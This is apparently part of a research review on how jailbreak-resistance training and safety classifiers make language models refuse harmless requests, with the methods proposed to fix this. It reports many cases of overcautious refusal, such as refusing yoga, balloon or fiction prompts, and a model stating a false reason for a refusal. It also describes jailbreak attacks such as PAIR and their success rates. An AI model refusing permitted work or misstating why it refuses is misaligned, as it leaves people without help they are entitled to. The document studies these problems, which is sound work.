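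Choosing the hardest jailbreaks made little difference when the researchers trained on jailbreaks alone, since attack success was already close to zero. In the mixed sets, Hard-Mixed training gave lower attack success than Random-Mixed training, by 2.8 points on the larger model and 3.4 on the smaller one, but it raised the refusal rate on jailbreak-shaped benign prompts by 11 to 19 points. On plain harmless prompts, Hard-Mixed did slightly better on the larger model and worse on the smaller one.

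Gupta and colleagues suggest that a wider range of jailbreaks teaches finer distinctions, but they didn't test this explanation. It would fit the question-answering experiments, in which a random sample of adversarial questions did less harm than the ones that had fooled a model. The parallel is loose, though, because even the Random set left out every jailbreak that had never worked. The jailbreak experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if developers also kept the failed attempts.

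The replies used as training targets may matter too. In R2D2, the model was trained to give one fixed refusal, whereas Gupta and colleagues used varied replies that their model wrote itself. Its refusals of harmless prompts still rose steeply, so varied wording is not enough to prevent this.

### No refusals on one test and 139 on another

How much this training appears to increase refusals of harmless requests depends heavily on which requests are tested. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model against jailbreaks produced by another language model. *CHASE* scored replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing harmful content. The average score across five kinds of attack not used in training fell from 0.479 to 0.272.

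The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. It answered 44.4% of the 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are safe.

| Type of safe prompt in XSTest | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with two meanings | 44% |
| Nonsensical discrimination against real groups | 44% |
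| Real discrimination against nonsensical groups | 40% |
| Alarming words applied to harmless targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 8% |

The training procedure helps explain the gap. In the reinforcement learning stage, every prompt was harmful, any answer received a reward of zero and any refusal received at least 0.55. Markasserithodi and colleagues left out harmless prompts because the model already handled them well, and because they expected it to stay helpful if they trained only a small set of added weights and kept the original ones fixed.

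The supervised stage that followed did include harmless prompts from Alpaca, the same source as the 100 test prompts. The model was therefore trained to answer requests much like those in the test, but had no comparable training on harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The proportion of harmless examples is unclear, because the paper gives a one-to-one ratio of harmless to harmful examples but also describes the data as three equal parts, two of them harmful.

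Zero refusals in 100 prompts also doesn't rule out a low refusal rate. A model that refuses 3% of such prompts would still answer all 100 about one time in 20.

Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the model's refusals on the grounds that it refuses mainly requests for stories, role-play and games, the framings that jailbreaks use most. They cite an earlier study in which 98% of jailbreaks collected from real use involved some form of pretending. They also quote a remark in the XSTest paper that refusing requests for unsafe responses in fictional settings may be worthwhile if it stops simple jailbreaks.

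The argument has several weaknesses. Even if nearly all jailbreaks use fiction, most requests that use fiction may be harmless. The quoted remark concerns requests for unsafe responses, whereas every prompt in the table can be answered safely. Fiction also doesn't account for all the refusals. The researchers group figurative language and harmless targets with role-play, but a person can write that a joke "killed" without inventing a story. The model did not answer 14 of the 25 prompts containing words with two meanings.

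The paper calls the refusal rate elevated but gives no XSTest score for the model before training, so it doesn't establish how many of the 139 failures the training caused. Training probably caused many of them, since reward in the first stage depended on refusing and other models of similar size have refused far fewer of these prompts. Testing the model before training would have taken little compute. Markasserithodi and colleagues also continued for two more rounds, which reduced the harmfulness score by 76% in total, but they report no XSTest results for those rounds.

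Some of the answers the model did give also became worse. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Scores fell most in mathematics, science and the humanities, while coding and extracting information from text were mostly unaffected.

### Attacking a model's internal activations

Latent-space adversarial training does not require new jailbreak prompts. While the model processes a harmful request, the developer alters the numbers it computes internally to make refusal less likely, then trains it to refuse anyway. Developers hope this will help the model resist jailbreaks with many different wordings, because the attack used in training does not depend on any particular wording.

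In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared four such methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They measured over-refusal with 130 borderline harmless prompts from OR-Bench. PAIR, the attack in the table, uses a language model to revise a jailbreak repeatedly.

| Method | PAIR attack success | OR-Bench prompts refused |
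|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 10.0% |
| LAT | 39.0% | 37.2% |
| Targeted-LAT | 11.3% | 44.6% |
| ReFAT | 23.9% | 29.2% |
| LATPC | 17.0% | 26.2% |

LATPC, the method Yi and colleagues propose, tries to undo over-refusal when the model is in use by detecting activations typical of borderline prompts and shifting them towards those of ordinary ones. Without this correction, the model refused 52.3% of the prompts. The corrected figure is uncertain, because another table gives 36.2% for what appears to be the same set-up. On either figure, refusals were well above the original 10%. Both the adversarial training and the correction also used examples from OR-Bench, so the model may do worse on borderline requests from other sources.

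Refusals rose similarly on two other models even with the correction, from 22.5% to 45.0% on Mistral-7B and from 13.1% to 33.1% on Gemma-7B. On Qwen2-7B they rose only from 28.5% to 29.7%, but that model also gained less protection. The strongest attack still worked 79.2% of the time, down from 88.7%.

None of this showed up in the study's tests of general knowledge. With LATPC, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, rose from 62.6% to 63.1%. Such tests contain few questions that a cautious model might refuse.

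Xhonneux and colleagues, who altered the numbers representing each word during training, found smaller increases in refusals. After training with CAT, their method that includes ordinary conversations, Gemma answered all 40 harmless prompts and Llama 2 answered 38, one fewer than before training. Zephyr, another open model, answered 39 after CAT but only 17 after R2D2. Phi-3-mini fell from 39 answers to 26 after CAT, but answered 36 after a second version of the method.

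These 40 prompts were requests like "Tell me a story", phrased in the same commanding style as the harmful training prompts. They work well for finding models that refuse a request just because of its grammar, as the R2D2 model did. It refused to tell a story when ordered to but agreed when asked politely, and it also agreed to a polite request for help building a bomb. The prompts don't test how a model treats harmless questions on dangerous subjects, so the low refusal rates are weak evidence about natural hard cases.

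### Jailbreak training with little extra refusal

The best contrary evidence comes from *WildTeaming at Scale*, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different parts of WildJailbreak. Unlike Gupta and colleagues' study, it started from a model with no chat training and added 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed. The attack success rates and the refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks are from WildJailbreak's test set.

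| Safety data added | Attack success | Jailbreak-shaped benign prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Plain harmful | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Plain harmful and jailbreaks | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Jailbreaks and jailbreak-shaped benign | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

This comparison includes the group that Gupta and colleagues lacked. Training on plainly worded harmful requests barely changed how often the model refused benign prompts written like jailbreaks, while training on jailbreaks raised that refusal rate above 50%. The model therefore seems to have learned to refuse the jailbreak format itself.

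Adding harmless prompts with the same disguises to the training data almost eliminated the problem, and attack success rose by only 1.5 points. These prompts may also have helped against unfamiliar attacks. On jailbreaks that people had written for a different collection, attack success was 36.7% after training on harmful data alone and 14.0% after training on all four parts, though some of that difference may reflect the larger amount of data.

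Refusal rates on XSTest differed little between versions, ranging from 6.8% to 10.4%, a difference of nine prompts out of 250. Training on jailbreaks alone gave a slightly lower rate than adding no safety data. The full dataset's good result may be partly due to its plain harmless prompts, which the researchers asked GPT-4 to write based on XSTest's categories. That can't explain the result for jailbreaks alone, which used none of those prompts.

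Training on jailbreaks alone left XSTest refusals low here, but it increased refusals of plain prompts sevenfold for Gupta and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the 300,000 general examples used here, which kept training the model to answer normal requests. The model still refused harmless prompts in disguise, which fits a warning in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that generic harmless data can leave severe over-refusal on requests close to the harmful training prompts.

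The reason mixing worked so much better in *WildTeaming at Scale* is less clear. That study used about 50,000 jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, compared with 1,194 at the point where Gupta and colleagues tested their models. It also began with a model that had never learned to refuse, whereas Llama 3 already refused 22.4% of such prompts. Both differences would favour *WildTeaming at Scale*, but neither team varied them separately.

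The favourable refusal rate of 1.6% represents four refusals on 250 test prompts, which were made by the same method as the training prompts. The XSTest result is better evidence of how the training transfers to a different kind of harmless request, and it suggests no harm and no clear benefit. Neither test measures the quality of the answers.

### Safeguards tested on real traffic

Developers can also leave the chat model alone and put a separate classifier in front of it. This avoids teaching the model to refuse, but the classifier can still block harmless requests. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) built a detector for a type of language model that drafts many words of its answer at once. It cut average attack success from 63.3% to 3.3%. The effect on refusals again depended on the test. They rose from zero to 0.74% on standard science, mathematics and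 programming questions, and from 12.2% to 15.6% on XSTest.

Anthropic tested its first classifier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and Anthropic reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The same classifiers reduced the success rate of a set of advanced jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

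A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. A first check that used little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more thorough second check, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of requests. This is strong evidence that a safeguard against a narrow set of dangers can leave most people unaffected.

It is much weaker evidence about natural hard cases, because they are a small part of all traffic. Suppose one request in 2,000 resembles the toxicologist's question about colchicine. A classifier that blocked all of those requests and nothing else would have a refusal rate of 0.05%. To find out how it treats toxicologists, a developer would have to collect their requests and measure the refusal rate on those alone.

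Safeguards that rarely trigger on average can still affect one group of users often, as Claude Fable 5 showed in 2026. At its launch in June, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, a less capable model answered instead, so users usually got a weaker answer rather than a refusal. But in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?" *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows that the weaker model also took over for outside testers on every task in one benchmark, ProgramBench.

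In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 now receives most questions about symptoms and lab results, but questions that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about toxicology, still go to the weaker model.

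## Why do safety-trained models refuse harmless requests, and which training changes reduce it?

Researchers have proposed several causes for these extra refusals, and most have built a training method around the cause they favour. These methods usually reduce refusals in their developers' own tests, but nearly all of those tests use look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that a person or a model wrote to resemble harmful ones. The studies rarely check the quality of the answers that replace the refusals.

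### Harmless wording in harmful training prompts

Most harmful training prompts contain a lot of harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors endorse a product as if they were real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training pairs the whole message with a refusal, so a model may learn to associate making videos or endorsing products with refusing. The paper calls these harmless parts of the prompt refusal triggers.

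To find these triggers, the researchers asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful prompt, then rewrite the prompt to keep those events and change only what was needed to remove the harm. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the new version, they tried again. A trigger in their experiments is therefore a whole rewritten request rather than a single word.

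They then tested whether safety training made a model refuse the triggers. A version of Llama 3 altered to remove its safety behaviour refused 3.6% of them. After training with a weight of 0.2 on refusals of harmful prompts and 0.8 on ordinary instructions, it refused 71.4% of the triggers and 45.4% of looser rewrites that dropped several details, such as a question about safely obtaining documents from an office. This fits the explanation that the model refuses prompts similar to the harmful ones, but the looser rewrites are also blander. Llama 2 refused 22.2% of the triggers and 3.2% of the loosest rewrites even before the same kind of training, so similarity to the harmful prompts may not account for the whole difference.

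The remedy pairs the triggers with helpful answers and uses them as the harmless part of the training data. The researchers compared 248 triggers with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
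| Look-alikes refused, OR-Bench hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| General dialogue prompts refused, Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused, GSM8K | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |

Using the triggers led to far fewer refusals of harmless prompts than using Alpaca, but also to a few more harmful answers. Refusals were still more common than before training on every harmless test in the table, although the paper states that its method brings them below their original level.

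The comparison may also make the triggers look better than they are, because a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is much more overcautious than safety-trained models usually are. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained a Llama 3 model of the same size on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and it still answered 59% of OR-Bench prompts.

The harmless examples had to match the harmful ones closely. Training on rewrites that dropped just one detail from each trigger raised refusals on Koala from 21.1% to 54.6%, almost as high as with Alpaca. If this holds generally, a toxicologist's chance of getting an answer may depend on whether the developer trained the model on harmless requests very similar to theirs.

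Koala is the closest of these tests to real use, since it draws partly on public sources such as Stack Exchange, but it is a general dialogue set and not a collection of hard cases. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases and didn't grade the answers, even for the maths problems.

### Stock refusals in the training answers

The wording of the training answers can also matter. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) noticed that most answers to harmful prompts in a common safety dataset begin with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then explain what is wrong with the request. They used a language model to rewrite 256 of these answers in several ways, keeping the prompts the same, and trained base models, which had no earlier chat training, on each version together with 1,024 Alpaca examples.

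The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and OKTest, like XSTest, is a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training answer to harmful prompts | AdvBench requests answered | XSTest safe prompts answered | OKTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 48% | 44% |
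| Stock refusal at the end of the explanation | 2% | 60% | 54% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 71% | 60% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered. On a second set of harmful requests, the share answered rose from 2% to 6%. Success rates on four collections of harmful and jailbreak prompts hardly changed, averaging 21% with the stock refusal and 20% without it. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

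Kim and Kim suggest that a fixed opening teaches a model to react to superficial cues. For example, a model could learn to begin with "I'm sorry" whenever a request contains "blow up", whether it is about a house or a balloon. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained with stock refusals declined and urged caution when handling balloons, while the model trained only on explanations gave the steps.

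This may also help explain why varied refusals did not protect the model trained by Gupta and colleagues, since differently worded refusals can all begin with an apology. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the model had already learned to refuse before Gupta and colleagues trained it.

Kim and Kim used a language model to judge each reply. This was stricter than searching for stock refusal phrases, because the model also counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures. Its judgements agreed well with people's. Kim and Kim did not grade the accuracy or usefulness of the answers that passed, and both harmless test sets contain only requests that resemble harmful ones.

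### A single direction for refusal

Other researchers have looked for the cause in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these numbers over a set of harmful instructions and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first:

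$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, *r*, is a refusal direction, meaning that moving the activations along it makes refusal more or less likely. The researchers found one in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding *r* to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions, while removing that direction largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

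In one test, researchers asked a Gemma model for three physical benefits of yoga. It normally listed them, but with the refusal direction added, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance. The added direction caused the refusal, so the model's explanation cannot have been the real reason.

These experiments suggest that a model may refuse a harmless prompt simply because the prompt pushes its activations too far in this direction. They don't show which prompts do this or why.

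In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish 100 harmful prompts from 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The probes separated the two sets accurately, but they classified 100 harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful ones much as they classified the harmful prompts.

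The model may still have the information to tell look-alikes from harmful prompts. The probes had only learned to separate harmful prompts from bland instructions, which they could have done by detecting alarming vocabulary or a sensitive topic. A probe trained on look-alikes and harmful prompts might have found a difference.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, did see such a difference when they plotted the activations of a Llama 2 chat model in two dimensions. Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes formed distinguishable groups at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. The model may therefore represent the distinction partway through and then fail to use it. However, a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the detail in the activations, so the groups may remain separate in ways it doesn't show.

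To reduce refusals of harmless requests, Zhang and colleagues make two changes to a method that trains a model to move its activations away from those associated with harmful answers. They give less weight to harmful examples whose activations resemble those of harmless requests that look harmful. They also put part of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training text, so the model learns to refuse after seeing more evidence of harm.

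| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Look-alikes refused before | Look-alikes refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 8.6% | 40.3% | 25.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 14.8% |

Only Llama 3 improved substantially on both safety and refusals of harmless look-alikes. Mistral became much safer but refused more look-alikes, and Qwen hardly changed. Llama's refusal rate fell from 65.2% to 39.0% on OR-Bench, which had also supplied look-alikes for the training, and from 44.4% to 24.8% on FalseReject, but it rose slightly on PHTest. The tests of general ability covered subjects such as mathematics and factual knowledge, and did not measure the quality of answers to look-alikes.

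### How training on one prompt changes the response to another

Similar activations matter because each training step changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. Chen and colleagues express the effect through a refusal preference for a look-alike *x*:

$$m(x)=\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x)-\log p(\text{answer}\mid x)$$

A positive value means that the model gives a particular refusal a higher probability than a particular helpful answer. Training works with gradients, which point in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Let *g*<sub>harm</sub> be the gradient from a batch of harmful prompts paired with refusals. Let *g*<sub>refuse</sub> and *g*<sub>answer</sub> be the gradients that the look-alike would produce if its target were the refusal or the answer. A step of size η on the harmful batch then changes the preference by approximately:

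$$\Delta m(x)\approx\eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{answer}},\ g_{\text{harm}}\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists of numbers, which is large and positive when the lists point in similar directions. If *g*<sub>harm</sub> is more like *g*<sub>refuse</sub> than like *g*<sub>answer</sub>, training the model to refuse the harmful batch also makes it more likely to refuse the look-alike.

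With invented numbers, suppose that η is 0.01, the product of *g*<sub>refuse</sub> with *g*<sub>harm</sub> is 5, and the product of *g*<sub>answer</sub> with *g*<sub>harm</sub> is 1. One step raises *m* by 0.04, which increases the ratio of the refusal's probability to the answer's by about 4%. If the gradients stayed the same, 100 steps would raise *m* by 4 and multiply that ratio by about 55.

Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama 2. They also found that gradients from different harmful prompts were similar, so their effects accumulated, while gradients from look-alikes pointed in more varied directions. This could explain why adding correctly answered look-alikes to the training data often helps without solving the problem, since the harmful examples keep pushing the model back towards refusal.

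Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring how strongly training on one prompt would affect the first word of the response to another. Harmful prompts had a strong influence on harmless look-alikes, and it stayed fairly constant throughout safety training. They used only 25 prompts of each kind.

### Separating look-alikes before safety training

Lu and colleagues' method, contrastive refinement, tries to weaken this influence before the model learns to refuse. It has two stages.

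1. The researchers take 250 safe XSTest prompts and 500 harmful ones. They train the model to make activations at a middle layer more alike within each group and less alike between the groups. Pairs that the model finds hard to separate count for more. The later layers stay fixed.
2. They then give the model ordinary safety training, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe refusals.

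They compared this with ordinary safety training, both alone and with the XSTest prompts added as extra examples. In the table, general answer quality is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answer to one from the model with ordinary training, so 50% means no difference.

| Model and training | OR-Bench prompts answered | PHTest prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts | General answer quality |
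|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 34% | 80% | 95% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest prompts added | 53% | 83% | 95% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, contrastive refinement | 71% | 91% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 59% | 85% | 93% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, XSTest prompts added | 59% | 85% | 91% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, contrastive refinement | 85% | 90% | 91% | 46.0% |

Contrastive refinement reduced refusals of look-alikes, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, much more than adding the same look-alikes to the training data did. This supports the idea that the model has to separate look-alikes from harmful prompts internally. Refusals also fell on look-alikes from other sources. This result is more convincing than both models answering 93% of XSTest prompts, because those prompts were part of the training.

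The method slightly reduced safety and made general answers somewhat worse on both models, but a smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved on all four measures. Lu and colleagues measured quality with AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, so the results show whether the method damaged everyday answers. They checked replies to the look-alikes only by searching for refusal phrases.

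Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, adds a similar separation step and also alters the gradients. It first identifies the few directions in which the harmful prompts' gradients are concentrated. When the model trains on a look-alike with a helpful answer, GOAL removes the part of the look-alike's gradient that lies in those directions, so that learning to answer doesn't reinforce refusal. It leaves the harmful prompts' gradients unchanged to preserve safety, so training on those prompts can still push the model towards refusing look-alikes. The paper reports relative gains over the next-best method of up to 14.03% in reducing over-refusal and 1.20% in safety.

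### Reasoning that justifies a decision already made

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This should help with ambiguous requests, because the model can consider several meanings before it responds. But the yoga example shows that the reason a model gives for a refusal may not be what caused it, and the same could be true of reasoning written before the answer.

Safety training may encourage models to refuse harmless requests. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) points out that a maths problem usually has one correct answer, while many different replies to a harmful prompt count as safe. Refusing everything that looks doubtful can therefore be easier to learn than working out a suitable response to each prompt, and once a model refuses by default, its reasoning has little effect on its replies.

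Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, call such reasoning a "rubber stamp". They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and scored the harmfulness of both the reasoning and the final answer. The reasoning usually stayed safe throughout. When it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar conclude that the models either avoid thinking about dangerous interpretations or follow them to a harmful answer.

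The evidence that the model's reasoning merely confirms a decision it has already made is rather indirect. A model can be right to refuse a plainly harmful request quickly, and the experiment did not include ambiguous requests, where considering several meanings would matter most.

Their remedy trains the model to explore the harmful interpretation and then return to a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the reasoning *z* and the answer *y* receive opposing rewards:

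$$r_{\text{reasoning}}=\min\big(\text{harm}(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_{\text{answer}}=1-\text{harm}(y)$$

An automated moderation tool scores harm from 0 to 1, and the cap of 0.3 limits the reward for harmful reasoning. On harmless prompts, the model receives a reward for a helpful answer instead.

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, so the reasoning reward dominated the rest of training. The reasoning became far more harmful than intended, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then excluded responses whose answers already had the highest safety score, but this made the reasoning less harmful over time, when they wanted it to explore some harmful ideas. Finally, they applied each reward only to its own part of the response. The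 reasoning then explored harmful ideas to a limited extent while the answers stayed safe.

The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on a measure that combines the share of jailbreaks it resisted with the share of harmless look-alikes it didn't refuse. A model rewarded only for its final answer scored 0.892, and one trained with the combined reward scored 0.910. All three used the same base model and training data, so the separate rewards probably caused the improvement.

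The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared results. It favours models with uneven results, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a better balance. A model that resisted every jailbreak but answered only 60% of look-alikes would score 0.825, while one with 80% on both would score 0.8.

The look-alikes, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, came from XSTest, FalseReject and Fortress, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A tenth of the harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench. SEAR had a higher average score than the two comparison models on tests in mathematics, science and reading, so the harmful reasoning doesn't seem to have damaged its general ability. Kim and Kumar rewarded helpful answers during training but measured only refusals on the look-alikes. A developer would have to decide whether to show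 users the reasoning, since some of it is harmful by design.

### Safety rules and worked examples

Deliberative alignment is an OpenAI procedure in which a model reasons about a written policy and later has to recall it without seeing it. Its success depends partly on how well the policy covers the requests people make. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website that they host themselves. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would forbid this exercise, even though the target is part of a lesson.

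The researchers compared detailed rules with a short, general instruction accompanied by example cases. They first put each version in the prompt without training the model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the detailed rules raised the success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly revises a jailbreak, from 44.4% to 78.3%, while the short instruction with cases raised it to 72.2%. Deepthought, a model built to reason before answering, became safer with either version, and more so with the cases. The detailed rules also made all three models tested less helpful on XSTest's safe prompts.

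Training worked better than prompting. After supervised training on 500 harmful requests, the PAIR jailbreak attack succeeded 38.0% of the time against Llama 3 when the training answers had used detailed rules, and 30.5% when they had used cases. But the case-based version also had much shorter rules, and the study didn't test short rules without cases, so the improvement may have come from the shorter rules as much as from the cases.

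The final method, CADA, uses reinforcement learning. The model receives a harmful request, short rules and relevant cases, then writes its reasoning and a response. It gets a reward of −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing after reasoning. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its original behaviour.

| Model | PAIR attack success before | PAIR attack success after | XSTest safe prompts answered before | XSTest safe prompts answered after |
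|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.4% | 20.4% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| Deepthought 8B | 84.0% | 76.2% | 88.8% | 91.2% |

CADA achieved these results even though its training contained only harmful requests, which made models refuse far more in other experiments. Withholding the reward for bare refusals, penalising the model for changing too much, and using a small training set of 500 requests may each have helped, but the study did not test them separately.

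With CADA, Llama 3 answered only about three more of the 250 harmless prompts, and Deepthought about six more. This is better evidence that CADA avoided adding refusals than that it reduced existing ones. XSTest is also an easy test, and harder harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones might have shown an increase in refusals. In the earlier comparisons, Jin and colleagues scored how informative the answers to safe prompts were, which most of these studies did not do. For CADA, they reported only the share of prompts that the model answered.

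### Training on answers that separate safe and unsafe meanings

FalseReject supplies many more examples, with about 15,000 look-alikes for training and 1,100 for testing. Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that trained the probes) built the prompts from people, places and objects mentioned in harmful requests. One model wrote the prompts and could revise each one after a second model judged and criticised it. Human annotators checked that the test prompts could be answered safely.

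Each training answer first acknowledges that the request has both safe and unsafe meanings, then answers the safe one in detail, explains the concerns about the unsafe one, and ends with a summary and a note of caution. The researchers mixed 1,300 of these examples with 12,000 general ones, trained several base models on the mix, and compared them with models trained only on the general examples.

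For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share of FalseReject test prompts that received at least a safe partial answer rose from 57.4% to 98.8%. On OR-Bench it rose only from 44.6% to 64.7%, so a large part of the gain was specific to prompts made the same way as the training data. Almost all responses to harmful prompts remained safe.

The researchers also trained reasoning versions of the models on general examples without safety data. Without FalseReject, the Llama 3 version responded safely to only 17.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With FalseReject, it responded safely to all of them and gave at least a safe partial answer to every OR-Bench prompt.

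These perfect results are partly due to the scoring, which gives full credit for a safe partial answer on every prompt, and the fixed plan trains the model to give answers close to that. The scores do not distinguish a useful answer from one that surrounds a little information with warnings. For example, telling the frightened dog owner to call a vet would help more than opening with a paragraph about the different reasons people ask about antifreeze.

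FalseReject also found no consistent relation between size and refusals among the 29 released models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters fully answered 78.4% of the test prompts, while one with 405 billion fully answered 56.3%. The models also differed in training, so larger models may still be better at telling look-alikes from harmful prompts, as Gupta and colleagues suspected. But the results suggest that making a model larger will not by itself stop it from refusing harmless requests.

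## What kind of safety training handles ambiguous requests best?

A harmless request that sounds alarming has one right answer. A dual-use request is harder because a model can understand it fully and still not know why the sender wants the answer. The best evidence so far favours training that rewards a model for how safe and useful its reply is, rather than for choosing correctly between answering and refusing. Most of that evidence comes from OpenAI, which introduced this kind of training with GPT-5 in August 2025.

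### Three replies to a question about fireworks

Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what current and wiring would ignite a small amount of pyrogen, a material found in fireworks, from 25 metres away, and how likely a misfire is. The same question could come from someone preparing a display, a student with a physics exercise or someone building a bomb.

OpenAI's o3, trained either to comply or to refuse, gave a full answer with calculations and a parts list, which helps all three senders. When the researchers reworded the question to sound slightly more sinister while still asking for the same information, o3 refused in one line. That refusal helps none of the senders.

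GPT-5 gave a safe partial answer to the original question. It withheld the figures, named the standards for professional displays and explained which data to request from the manufacturer. It also offered to write a circuit model with symbols instead of numbers. Someone preparing a display could work from this, and the student would get some help with the method. A bomb-maker could also look for the manufacturer's data, so the reply makes building a bomb harder but not impossible.

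Whether a partial answer is the best single reply for everyone depends on how much of the benefit and the harm it keeps. Let *R* be the expected harm of a full answer, across all the people who might send the message, divided by its expected benefit. Suppose that a partial answer keeps a fraction *f* of the benefit and a fraction *g* of the harm, and that a refusal does neither good nor harm. The partial answer then beats both alternatives when:

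$$\frac{1-f}{1-g}<R<\frac{f}{g}$$

If a partial answer keeps 60% of a full answer's benefit and 5% of its harm (these figures are invented), it is the best reply for any *R* between about 0.42 and 12. A full answer is better below that range and a refusal is better above it. But if the partial answer also kept 60% of the harm, it would never be better than both alternatives, and the developer would again have to choose between answering fully and refusing.

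### Rewarding safe and useful replies

OpenAI first changed its written policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, a model refused any prompt that sought advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled a request for it. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, for example, but not detailed instructions. If a user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should still refuse, even if the information is general enough to share.

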